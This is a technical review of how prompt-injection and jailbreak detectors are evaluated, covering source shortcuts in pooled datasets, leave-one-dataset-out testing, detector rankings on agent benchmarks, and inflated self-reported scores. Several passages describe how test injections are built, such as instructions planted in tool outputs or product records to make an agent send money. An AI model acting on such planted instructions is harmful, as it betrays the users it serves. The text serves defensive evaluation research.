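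Once a detector is running, its operator can estimate precision by reviewing a random sample of alarms. Suppose the detector flags 1,400 of 100,000 daily inputs, and a reviewer finds 14 attacks in a sample of 200 alarms. Precision is about 7%, which implies roughly 98 real attacks among that day's alarms, with a 95% interval of about 55 to 160. Attacks therefore probably make up at least 0.05% of all inputs, and the share could be much higher because the detector may have missed many attacks.

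## Data sources shared by training and test sets

Quirks in how a benchmark was made can give a detector a very high score on it, as with the agent sessions that Abbasi and colleagues studied. Pooling datasets creates many more such quirks. Many public datasets contain only attacks or only benign inputs, so researchers mix several of them and set aside a random part, often 20%, for testing. Every source then appears in both the training and test data, and a classifier can score well by recognising which dataset a text comes from.

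Suppose a team combines 1,000 attacks copied from a web forum with 1,000 ordinary business emails. Every email begins with a subject line, and none of the attacks does. The team trains a classifier on a random 80% of the texts and tests it on the rest. The classifier can label all 400 test inputs correctly just by treating any text without a subject line as an attack. Its F1 would then be 1.00, and a larger test set from the same two sources would give the same result. But the same classifier would miss every injection in an email assistant, because the injections arrive in emails with subject lines, and it would flag every harmless question in a chatbot, because chat messages don't have them.

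The split gives a valid estimate of a detector's performance on more texts from the same two sources, but not on an operator's traffic, which comes from other sources.

Researchers ran into this problem earlier, in malware detection. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) combined 10,000 benign Android apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, a mix that easily results from sampling a popular collection of apps. A well-known classifier had an F1 of 0.970 on this data. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, F1 fell to 0.886 and recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846. Malware that gets into Google Play may also be better hidden, which could explain some of the drop. But one of the five features that counted most towards "benign" was the web address of Google Play, so the classifier had at least partly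 learned to tell the stores apart.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models, using one benign dataset, the instruction collection Alpaca, and one dataset of harmful requests. On a random 20% of the same data, accuracy was at least 98.8% for every model. On two other collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, the same probes caught between 0% and 43%. The probe on Llama 3.1 70B trained with ForbiddenQuestions labelled almost everything benign, so it classified 94.6% of unfamiliar benign instructions correctly but caught only 0.4% of AdvBench.

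To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. After GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes passed 83% to 100%. The probes were clearly reacting to how the requests were phrased, though the experiment doesn't identify a single cue because rephrasing changes many things at once. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences and has no access to meaning, did nearly as well as the probes on the random split. That is a warning sign, and checking for it takes little compute.

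### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity, measures the same effect on a much larger collection, with 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, direct and indirect injections, and attempts to extract a password. Fomin merged a small password-extraction dataset into a much larger one, leaving 17 for testing. Six contain only attacks, five only benign texts, and six both.

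The detector is a probe on Llama 3.1 8B. It takes the activations of the model's last layer at the end of the user's message and feeds them to a logistic regression. Fomin first tested it by ordinary five-fold cross-validation, in which every fold contains prompts from every dataset. He then used leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, an established method in other areas of machine learning:

1. Remove one dataset and train the probe on all the others.
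2. Test the probe on the dataset left out.
3. Repeat this for each dataset in turn, fitting a new probe every time.
4. Report the accuracy on each dataset, and pool the scores of all prompts to compute one AUROC.

In cross-validation the AUROC was 0.996, and under LODO it was 0.912. The gap was larger for two smaller models.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
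|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUROCs in the last row imply a gap of 16.9 points, so one of the published figures is slightly off. Fomin also chose each model's layer partly by its LODO accuracy, which may make the LODO figures a little too high. Neither problem changes the finding that cross-validation gives all four models nearly the same score, although they differ by nine points on unfamiliar datasets.

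A classifier that recognises each prompt's dataset and knows what share of that dataset is malicious could use that share as the prompt's score, even if it could not otherwise tell an attack from a benign text. With the published sizes and shares, this classifier would have an AUROC of 0.97. At a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy would be 90% and its F1 0.88, compared with an F1 of 0.64 for flagging every prompt. A classifier could therefore reach a cross-validated AUROC of 0.97 on this collection without knowing anything about attacks. Under LODO, recognising the source gives no such advantage, so the probe's 0.912 shows that it learned something about attacks in general.

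Fomin tested a probe on the official test sets of six datasets, comparing its accuracy with and without other prompts from the same dataset in its training data.

| Dataset | Attack share | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
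| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Enron is a collection of business emails. The probe flagged 0.8% of the test emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had not. Mosscap is a collection of attempts to extract a password, all with the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). A classifier that recognises those instructions can flag the whole dataset, regardless of what the user wrote.

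The toy case doesn't explain the largest gap, which is for jayavibhav. Half of that dataset is malicious, so a classifier can't infer the label from the source. The probe must have learned how attacks differ from benign texts within that dataset, and this difference did not transfer to or from the other datasets. Differences in labelling may also contribute. If a mild role-play prompt is labelled an attack in one dataset but benign in the rest, a probe trained on the rest will misclassify it by that dataset's standard, and LODO will count the disagreement as a failure to generalise.

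The gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) results does not come only from datasets with a single class, or nearly one. Fomin found that the gap averaged 12.5 points on the five datasets with a real mix of classes, compared with 8.4 points overall. The overall figure may understate the problem, because some benign datasets are so easy that both methods give nearly perfect results.

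### Features that depend on one dataset

A probe's coefficients are hard to interpret because each number in a model's activations usually reflects several unrelated things. Fomin therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, and on average about 47 are active per token. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as role-play or text in another language.

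He then trained a logistic regression on the features and asked how much each coefficient depends on a single dataset. If w_j is the coefficient of feature j when all datasets are in the training data, and w_j^(−i) is its coefficient without dataset i, the retention of the feature is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps nearly all its weight whichever dataset is removed. One feature had a retention of 0.03 because it lost 97% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was removed. A negative retention means that the feature switches from indicating an attack to indicating a harmless prompt, or the reverse, when one of the datasets is removed.

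Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 for Gemma (44%). For Llama, the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts were about as active on benign prompts as on malicious ones, and mainly indicated which dataset a prompt came from. The other six were at least 1.5 times as active on malicious prompts, so a researcher who checked only that ratio would have mistaken them for real signs of attack.

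Low retention shows that a feature's coefficient depends on one dataset, but it doesn't prove that the feature is spurious. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcuts and supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks in the collection. A feature that responded to genuine extraction attempts would also lose its weight without Mosscap, because hardly any examples would remain to support it. Somebody still has to examine the feature to find out why it depends on one dataset.

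The clearest evidence that shortcuts are available is that a classifier can usually identify the dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained one that was right 96.6% of the time with the autoencoder's features and 89.1% with the raw activations. Random guessing among 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

When he removed the 14 shortcut features, the probe's average AUROC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. He therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts he identified cause the gap.

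### Remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tested seven standard remedies, the first six on Llama and the last on Gemma, and measured how each changed the overall leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) result.

| Remedy | What it does | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | penalises representations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | deletes the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
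| Weighting by dataset size | gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Weighting by square root of size | does the same less strongly | −0.5 |
| Weighting by category | balances the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | balances attacks and benign texts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Zeroing shortcut features | deletes the 22 shortcuts found for Gemma | +0.7 |

Subspace projection, which deletes the directions that identify datasets, is the most informative failure. Deleting 16 random directions instead changed almost nothing, so the loss came from the particular directions deleted. The effect also varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool responses. Fomin concludes that the directions that identify a dataset overlap with those that identify an attack,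 so deleting one kind damages the other. He tuned the remedies only moderately, so a better version of one may exist.

Another option is to change the training data so that every attack has a benign counterpart from the same source. Recognising the source then no longer helps the detector. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a way to do this for an email dataset that contains only attacks. A language model rewrites each attack email without the injection, which gives 272 attacks and 272 matching benign emails. This may introduce a new shortcut, since a language model has edited all the benign emails and none of the attacks.

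*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that standard probes for injections in tool outputs had learned the position and formatting of the injections in their training data. Adding "clean twins", which match an injected example but contain no injection, cut false alarms on such twins from 57% to 22%, and the pattern was the same in applications absent from the training data. That rate is still too high for most uses. The paper also warns that AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, uses the same attacker account number or email address throughout each application, so a detector may catch later injections by recognising that string.

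### What LODO can miss or distort

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing holds out one dataset, but similar attacks may remain in the others. Two datasets can contain attacks from the same generator or online forum, which makes the result look better than it would on a new kind of attack. Fomin's probe caught 71.1% of harmful requests, but only 44.6% when he held out both datasets of such requests together.

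Datasets can also contain copies of each other's texts. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in his collection had exact duplicates in another dataset. All of these were benign prompts from datasets that contained no attacks. When one of those datasets is held out for testing, copies of some of its prompts remain in the training data, so the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) accuracy on benign prompts is probably slightly too high.

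Near-copies are common even within one collection. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) sorts 25,000 prompts into groups of almost identical texts and finds 21,807 groups, so about 13% of the prompts repeat another one. Assigning each group entirely to training or to testing keeps near-copies from appearing in both. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, run cross-validation with and without such grouping and treat the difference in F1 as the benefit from leaked copies. Grouping catches repeated texts but not shared sources. In the toy case, a detector could still recognize all the emails by their subject line, even if no two were alike.

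Another check in the same paper can't detect leakage. Goehausen and Sousa shuffle the true labels, compare them with the detector's existing predictions, and find that F1 falls to chance level. Shuffling removes any relationship between the labels and the predictions, so this would happen with any detector, including one that had memorised the test set. The useful version of the check retrains the detector on shuffled labels, which they describe but do not do routinely.

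#### Scores from different models

The pooled AUROC of 0.912 has a technical weakness because LODO fits a new probe for each dataset, and pooling treats scores from different probes as if they were on the same scale. Suppose one probe gives the attacks in its test set 0.2 and the benign inputs 0.1, and another gives its attacks 0.9 and its benign inputs 0.8. Each probe has an AUROC of 1 on its own test set. With sets of equal size, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the benign inputs in the second set score higher than the attacks in the first.

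*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports that pooling scores across folds makes AUROC too low in ordinary cross-validation, on both synthetic and real data. One cause is that leaving out attacks lowers the share of attacks in the training data, so the new model gives the left-out attacks lower scores. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024), this effect pushes AUROC below 0.5 on random data, where it should be 0.5. Leaving out a whole dataset that contains only attacks changes this share more. Without Mosscap, the attack share in Fomin's training data drops from 47% to 41%, and without Enron it rises to 52%.

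Fomin gives both classes equal weight when he fits each probe, which should remove most of this effect, but it doesn't put the scores on a common scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for two of the datasets to 0.73 for jayavibhav, so some of the 8.4-point gap may come from pooling. The accuracies on individual datasets don't involve pooling and also show large gaps, although a poorly placed threshold can cause some of those too.

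Computing AUROC separately for each dataset avoids the problem, but it requires both attack and benign prompts, which only six of the 17 datasets contain. On those six, AUROC ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA, the benchmark of indirect injections, to 0.994 for SafeGuard.

#### F1 on a dataset with one class

F1 is even less suitable for single datasets. If a dataset contains only attacks, F1 depends only on recall, r, and equals 2r/(1 + r). The probe caught 42.8% of the attacks in HarmBench, so its F1 there would be 0.60. If a dataset contains only benign inputs, F1 is 0 if the detector raises any false alarms and undefined if it raises none. The probe's F1 is 0 on both Dolly and Enron, although it flagged 0.4% of the benign prompts in Dolly and 17.4% of those in Enron.

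Goehausen and Sousa leave single-class sources out of their average F1. The arithmetic is correct, but the average then doesn't reflect performance on those sources, which would make up 11 of the 17 in Fomin's collection. Accuracy works better for single-class sources because it equals recall on an all-attack dataset and 1 minus the false positive rate on an all-benign one.

F1 can be computed on the pooled data, but it depends heavily on the threshold. Under LODO, the probe for Llama had a pooled F1 of 0.793 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 0.848 at 0.01, the best threshold in hindsight. Both are lower than the 0.88 that the imaginary source-recognising classifier would get in cross-validation.

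Results on individual datasets also vary with the underlying language model. The LODO probe detected 98.9% of InjecAgent's injections with Llama 3.1 8B and none with Qwen 3.5 2B. An average over 17 datasets is therefore a poor predictor of the result on a new dataset.

### Released detectors on agent data

LODO requires retraining, so a researcher can't apply it to a finished detector from another organisation. In the October 2026 study that showed PIGuard's uneven results, Liu instead ran fifteen released detectors on several benchmarks and compared the rankings. He then searched the training data of the two detectors whose developers had published enough of it.

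Liu needed tool outputs with reliable labels. For each user task, AgentDojo includes the sequence of tool calls that solves it. Liu ran these calls without a language model and without any attack, which gave 339 outputs from 97 tasks, all certainly benign. He then placed an attack wherever AgentDojo allows one and reran the calls. He labelled an output injected if it differed from its counterpart in the clean run, and benign otherwise. Runs with three kinds of attack gave 432 injected and 585 benign outputs.

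Liu first tried the simpler method of searching the outputs for the attack text. AgentDojo splits long texts across lines when it formats an output, so the search missed every instance of one kind of attack and labelled those outputs benign. A detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

τ-bench, the benchmark of customer-service agents, has no attacks of its own. Liu appended instructions from InjecAgent to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write, and labelled the outputs in the same way. This gave 584 injected outputs to set against 1,533 benign ones. The third benchmark was BIPIA.

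The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. Recall is measured at the threshold that flags 1% of the benign inputs in each benchmark. The false positive rate (FPR) is measured at the default threshold on outputs from the clean runs.

| Detector | Recall, BIPIA | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
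| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 66.9% |

Of the fifteen detectors, PIGuard has the highest recall on BIPIA but ranks thirteenth on AgentDojo, where its false alarms at the default threshold would also stop more than half of the tasks. The difference in F1 is much smaller. At the default threshold, PIGuard's published rates on the labelled test sets give an F1 of 0.96 on BIPIA and 0.73 on AgentDojo. Its FPR on the benign outputs in the labelled AgentDojo set is 20%, and no threshold with few false alarms would make it usable there. A reader who saw only the two F1 scores would probably think PIGuard was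 weaker on AgentDojo but still usable.

Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often two benchmarks put a pair of detectors in the same order. The correlation is 1 if all pairs agree, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so their rankings showed almost no relationship. It was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, which both consist of tool outputs, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. None of these values is statistically significant, but with only fifteen detectors a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so a modest relationship between the benchmarks remains possible.

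False alarms were more consistent, with a significant correlation of 0.67 between the detectors' FPRs on AgentDojo and τ-bench. An operator can therefore learn something about a detector's false alarms on one agent's outputs by testing it on another's. Ordinary prose is a poor substitute for agent outputs in such a test, as ProtectAI v2's low FPR on emails and web pages shows.

Differences between the attacks may explain some of the disagreement in recall. AgentDojo's injections all try to make the agent take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes injections that ask for an unrelated harmless task or change the style of the answer. PIGuard caught 93% of the injections asking for unrelated tasks, while no other detector caught more than 39%. A detector not designed to flag such requests will rank low on BIPIA even if it works as intended.

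### Searching the training data

Liu searched the training data that PIGuard's developers published for the opening characters of every attack and every clean text in BIPIA, and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. The data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none from the test half, so the developers had kept to this division. However, the data also contained 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, which appear with both halves of the attacks.

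PIGuard's recall was 95.1% on the test half of BIPIA and 97.9% on both halves together, so familiarity with the exact attacks added little. It did well on the test half because those attacks come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of text as those in the training half. This is a fair test by the usual rules, but the score measures performance only on data like BIPIA.

The same training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts with a median length of 178 characters. On τ-bench, where the instructions appear inside long product records, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on an instruction gave no visible advantage when the surrounding text changed. However, the comparison could easily miss an advantage of several points,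 because the nine unseen instructions cover only about 85 outputs if all 62 appear equally often.

The other detector with traceable training data is Horizon-Labs, which had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks. Its developers trained it partly on five public datasets of injections hidden in documents and tool responses. Liu searched them and found no attack from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. He concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form, and that overlap in attack text matters much less.

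The comparison of seen and unseen instructions supports the second half of that conclusion, but the evidence for the first half is weaker. PIGuard and Horizon-Labs differ in more than their data, since Horizon-Labs is also newer and larger and processes four times as many tokens at once. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, although its documentation mentions no such training.

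An experiment with a single detector shows more directly that form matters, at least for false alarms. AgentDojo's outputs are lists of named fields. When Liu removed the field names and left the values, PIGuard's FPR at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its recall stayed at about 74%. PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the injections at the 1% FPR threshold.

Liu states several limits. Both agent benchmarks are simulations whose records are tidier than real web pages. He chose the product names and the InjecAgent instructions for τ-bench himself, and other choices could favour other detectors. He did not test commercial detectors that run behind an interface. The search finds only exact copies, so it would miss a paraphrase of a test attack in the training data. For the other thirteen detectors, he had only the developers' own descriptions of their data.

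Dates can sometimes rule out overlap without a search of the training data. Liu also tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge. The model's training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release, so its 55.3% recall on AgentDojo can't come from training on the benchmark.

### Two catalogues of pitfalls

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors. Sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, meaning training on information that would not be available in practice, affected 73%. They found clear cases of spurious correlations, the error in the Android example, in only 20%. That figure is probably too low, because a reviewer can seldom spot such a correlation unless the paper examines why its classifier decides as it does.

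Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, did the same for 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. They judged data leakage to be present in 20 papers and likely in another 27, often because the test data had been public before the model's training ended. However, public data do not always end up in a model. When they gave seven models the first half of each of 100 software change notes and 100 functions from a well-known public dataset, none of the models completed any of them correctly.

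They also measured how leakage affects F1 by adding part of the test set to the training data of a model that finds security flaws in code. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and F1 kept rising almost in proportion as they added more.

In that experiment, the same inputs appear in training and testing, and a search for duplicates would reveal them. The problem in both prompt-attack studies is harder to notice. Fomin's random split would inflate scores even if no prompt appeared twice, and PIGuard's 95.1% involves no attack from its training data. The random split combines what Arp and colleagues call sampling bias and spurious correlations. They advise against mixing incompatible sources and recommend comparing every complex detector with a simple one, as Wang and colleagues did with naive Bayes.

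Evertz and colleagues recommend test data created after the model's training ended, which rules out copied inputs. This would not help when the training and test data come from the same generator. If BIPIA gained another 75 attacks next month, made the same way and placed in the same kinds of email, they would pass the date check, and PIGuard would probably still catch almost all of them.

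## Attacks generated or chosen by the defence's own authors

Researchers who build a detector usually also build its test, and many write or generate the attacks themselves. They often have to, because public collections seldom cover a new kind of attack. But PIGuard's recall on BIPIA showed how much a detector can gain when its training and test attacks come from the same generator. Researchers who control the generator, the labels and the tuning can raise or lower the score without meaning to.

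### Five ways to shape a test

| What the authors do | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Write the test attacks themselves | Either |
| Generate them with the model or templates that produced the training attacks | Raises it |
| Filter them with a judge related to the detector | Either |
| Tune thresholds or prompts on the same attack families | Raises it |
| Add missed attacks to the defence and score it again | Raises it on the same attacks, either on new ones |

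Authors who write their own attacks tend to base them on the same idea of an attack that guided the detector's design, which makes the attacks easier to catch. But they also know the detector's weaknesses and can target them. SHIELD had its two lowest F1 scores on the two sponge attacks that members of its team had designed.

When the same generator produces the training and test attacks, they have similar phrasing, length and format. Shire and Kim saw the same kind of effect with benign inputs, where training on written hard negatives barely improved performance on public ones.

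A filter changes recall if it keeps caught and missed attacks at different rates. Suppose the detector's recall on the unfiltered attacks is r, and the filter keeps a fraction k₁ of the attacks it catches and k₂ of those it misses. Recall after filtering, r′, then satisfies

r′/(1 − r′) = (k₁/k₂) × r/(1 − r).

Filtering the attacks in a test set can raise or lower a detector's recall. For example, a detector might catch 70% of the unfiltered attacks, but its authors keep only those that a judge recognises as harmful. If the judge uses the same language model as the detector, it will probably overlook some of the same attacks. If it keeps 95% of the attacks the detector catches and 50% of those the detector misses, recall rises to 82%. Authors who instead keep mainly attacks that fooled an older detector make the test harder. If they keep 50% of the attacks the new detector catches and 95%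 of those it misses, recall falls to 55%.

Tuning a detector on the same attack families as the test raises its score, even if the tuning and test inputs are different. The instruction for SHIELD's judge was tuned this way.

A detector that compares inputs with stored attacks will recognise almost any attack its authors add to the store. If it misses 200 of 1,000 attacks and its authors add those 200, recall on the same test rises from 80% to about 100%. The additions may also help it detect new attacks, but they may cause false alarms on benign inputs that resemble them.

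### Scores at home and elsewhere

Changing the generator alone can reduce a perfect score to zero. *Beyond Pattern Matching* evaluates prompt-shield, an open-source detector that combines hand-written search patterns with methods from other fields. One component looks for abrupt changes in writing style, which may show where an attacker inserted text into a document. This component had an F1 of 1.000 on a synthetic test that the project built from templates. The paper lists the risk of self-evaluation on that test among its limitations.

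The July 2026 revision added 50 business documents that had not been used to design any component, 30 of which contained a paraphrased injection. The style component caught none of the 30, so its F1 was 0.000. The project also generated these documents itself, using a language model and templates. Both the attacks and the type of document changed, so the result does not show which of the two the component had depended on.

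Combining the style component with the search patterns and a component that aligns inputs with known attacks gave a recall of 0.733 and an F1 of 0.815. These figures correspond to catching 22 of 30 attacks and raising 2 false alarms on 20 benign documents. Flagging all 50 documents would give an F1 of 0.75, which is only slightly lower.

The paper also reports recall on 8,276 attacks from three outside sources. Recall was 64.0% on attacks from the 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, 55.2% on attacks from Garak, a vulnerability scanner, and 85.2% on InjecAgent. Only the hand-written patterns were active in these tests, so the results provide no outside evidence for the new components.

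*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) presents both a detector and a benchmark. The detector uses a language model to summarise the operator's instructions and the user's input as short task descriptions. It flags the input if any of the user's tasks is unrelated to the operator's. The benchmark, PromptSleuth-Bench, has an easy level with established attacks, a medium level that adds new techniques, and a hard level that mixes attacks with legitimate tasks in the same input.

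The table compares PromptSleuth, using two different language models, with two earlier detectors. DataSentinel-Bench comes from the developers of DataSentinel. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Recall, DataSentinel-Bench | FPR | Recall, PromptSleuth-Bench | FPR | Recall, AgentDojo | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 100.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 5.0 | 51.2 | 0.0 |
| PromptArmor | 96.3 | 0.7 | 91.8 | 9.3 | 88.3 | 3.6 |
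| PromptSleuth, GPT-4.1-mini | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 14.5 | 94.7 | 2.9 |
| PromptSleuth, GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 96.6 | 2.4 |

DataSentinel makes no errors on its developers' benchmark but misses about half of the attacks in AgentDojo and two-thirds of those in PromptSleuth-Bench. PromptSleuth's performance drops much less outside its own benchmark. With GPT-5-mini, it misses 0.07% of the attacks in its own benchmark and 3.4% of those in AgentDojo.

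PromptSleuth beats PromptArmor on AgentDojo as well as on PromptSleuth-Bench, which its own authors made, but its advantage is much larger on PromptSleuth-Bench. PromptArmor misses more than 100 times as many attacks as the GPT-5-mini version of PromptSleuth on that benchmark, and about three times as many on AgentDojo.

A defence can also score worse on its own authors' benchmark than on someone else's. With GPT-4.1-mini, PromptSleuth's false positive rate is 14.5% on PromptSleuth-Bench and 2.9% on AgentDojo. If each test had equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, its F1 would be 0.93 on PromptSleuth-Bench and 0.96 on AgentDojo. Wang and colleagues attribute the false positives to inputs with several tasks, where the model misclassifies part of the data as an instruction.

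PromptSleuth-Bench incorporates parts of the other two benchmarks, so the three are not independent. The team tried several other public datasets but left out the results, citing doubtful labels and limited use. Those may be good reasons, but readers cannot tell whether the omitted results would have made PromptSleuth look better or worse.

DataSentinel's results on PromptSleuth-Bench are also inconsistent. An earlier comparison in the paper gives its miss rates at the three levels as 0%, 55% and 28%, so the overall miss rate on the same data cannot be 67%. The two comparisons must use different samples or settings, or one contains an error.

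### Settings fitted to the test's attack families

Wang and colleagues compared language models and instructions for PromptSleuth on 100 inputs from their own benchmark, 57 of them benign. With the instruction they chose, GPT-4.1-mini made no errors on this sample, but its FPR on the full benchmark was 14.5%. At that rate, the chance of no false alarms on 57 randomly chosen benign inputs would be about 1 in 7,000. The sample was a poor guide to the number of false alarms, and it must have been much easier than the full benchmark unless something else changed between the two tests.

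JailGuard (2023) has more settings to fit. Zhang and colleagues assembled 11,000 text and image inputs, including 15 types of attack, eight of them jailbreaks and seven injections. JailGuard can alter an input in 18 ways, and its default policy combines three of them. The team chose these three, and how often to use each, from results on a development set.

JailGuard's default policy had an accuracy of 82.90% on images and 86.14% on text. Zhang and colleagues warn that these results may not hold for unseen attacks, because they obtained the settings from thousands of examples of the same 15 attack types. They advise developers to retune JailGuard for their own model before using it.

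JailGuard's best reported accuracy on each attack type ranges from 76.56% to 100%. These figures use whichever way of altering the input worked best for each attack type, chosen after seeing the results. An operator cannot make that choice without knowing which type of attack the next input will contain. The results of the default policy, which exceeded 70% on ten types of text attack, are therefore more relevant.

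Keeping only attacks that had succeeded against the target model probably raised JailGuard's recall. JailGuard detects an attack when small alterations break it in some copies of the input but not others. If the original attack fails, the model will probably refuse all the copies, so the answers agree and JailGuard lets the input pass. An operator may not mind missing an attack that does no harm, but the recall applies only to attacks that work against that model.

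### One miss in 24,145 attacks

*Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the highest scores in this field. Its detector combines a similarity search, a fine-tuned classifier and a general-purpose language classifier, and sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer. It missed one of 24,145 attack prompts and raised seven false alarms, giving an F1 that rounds to 1.00.

The published precision is 100.00% and the recall 99.97%. The error counts give a precision of 99.97% and a recall that rounds to 100.00%, so the two published figures were probably swapped, which does not affect F1.

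A more serious problem is that many of the test attacks may also have been in the training data. Hasan and colleagues split a dataset they call HarmBench-28K into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. If it has about 28,000 prompts, as its name suggests, the test part has only about 4,200, far fewer than the 24,145 test attacks. Only about 8,400 prompts lie outside the training part, so if all the test attacks came from this dataset, at least 15,700 of them were also in the training data. The dataset may be larger than its name suggests, or some of the test attacks may come from elsewhere, but Hasan and colleagues do not explain the difference.

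Hasan and colleagues also write that they trained the classifier on more than 56,000 samples from HarmBench-28K and a second corpus. This contradicts their statement elsewhere that they reserved the second corpus for evaluation and that it did not overlap with the training data. They tuned the decision threshold on HarmBench-28K and acknowledge that this threshold may not suit other attacks.

Sentra-Guard's scores on outside datasets are nearly perfect too, but some of them are impossible. One set has 100 harmful prompts, so recall on it has to be a whole-number percentage, yet the paper reports 99.89%. On a set of 100 benign prompts, it reports 99.96% accuracy but also no false alarms, which would make the accuracy 100%.

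A separate test in five languages produced lower figures. In English, Sentra-Guard's recall ranged from 96.5% to 99.5%, depending on which language model it was protecting. Even at 99.5%, it missed about 120 times as large a share of attacks as in the main test.

After the main test, Hasan and colleagues added the one attack the detector had missed to its database and the seven false alarms to its benign examples. The detector would probably get a perfect score if the test were repeated, but the test would contain no new attacks. They also report that adding 500 confirmed attacks improved recall by 4.2%. That improvement must come from a different test, because recall in the main one was already too high to rise that much. They do not say whether the same 500 attacks were used to measure the improvement.

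### Where 5,000 test inputs came from

Questions like these are much easier to answer when researchers publish every test input and decision. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) did so for their own defence, CASCADE, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to tools. CASCADE checks text with search patterns and a similarity search, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. A local language model can also review some of the referrals.

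The test has 3,479 attacks and 1,521 benign inputs. The researchers took some of the texts from public collections and wrote others based on the category names in security catalogues. The audit found that 3,281 of the 5,000 inputs are texts inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate a tool call. Nearly all of these texts also appear in the test without a wrapper. Grouping each text with its copies leaves at most 1,286 independent groups of inputs.

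Four of the wrappers appear only around attacks and the fifth only around benign texts. A rule that checks only the wrapper catches 73% of all attacks and raises no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.84. CASCADE's standalone rule engine, which has 93 search patterns, scores 0.75. The researchers created this shortcut themselves when they enlarged their test, whereas the shortcuts in the datasets Fomin studied came from combining sources.

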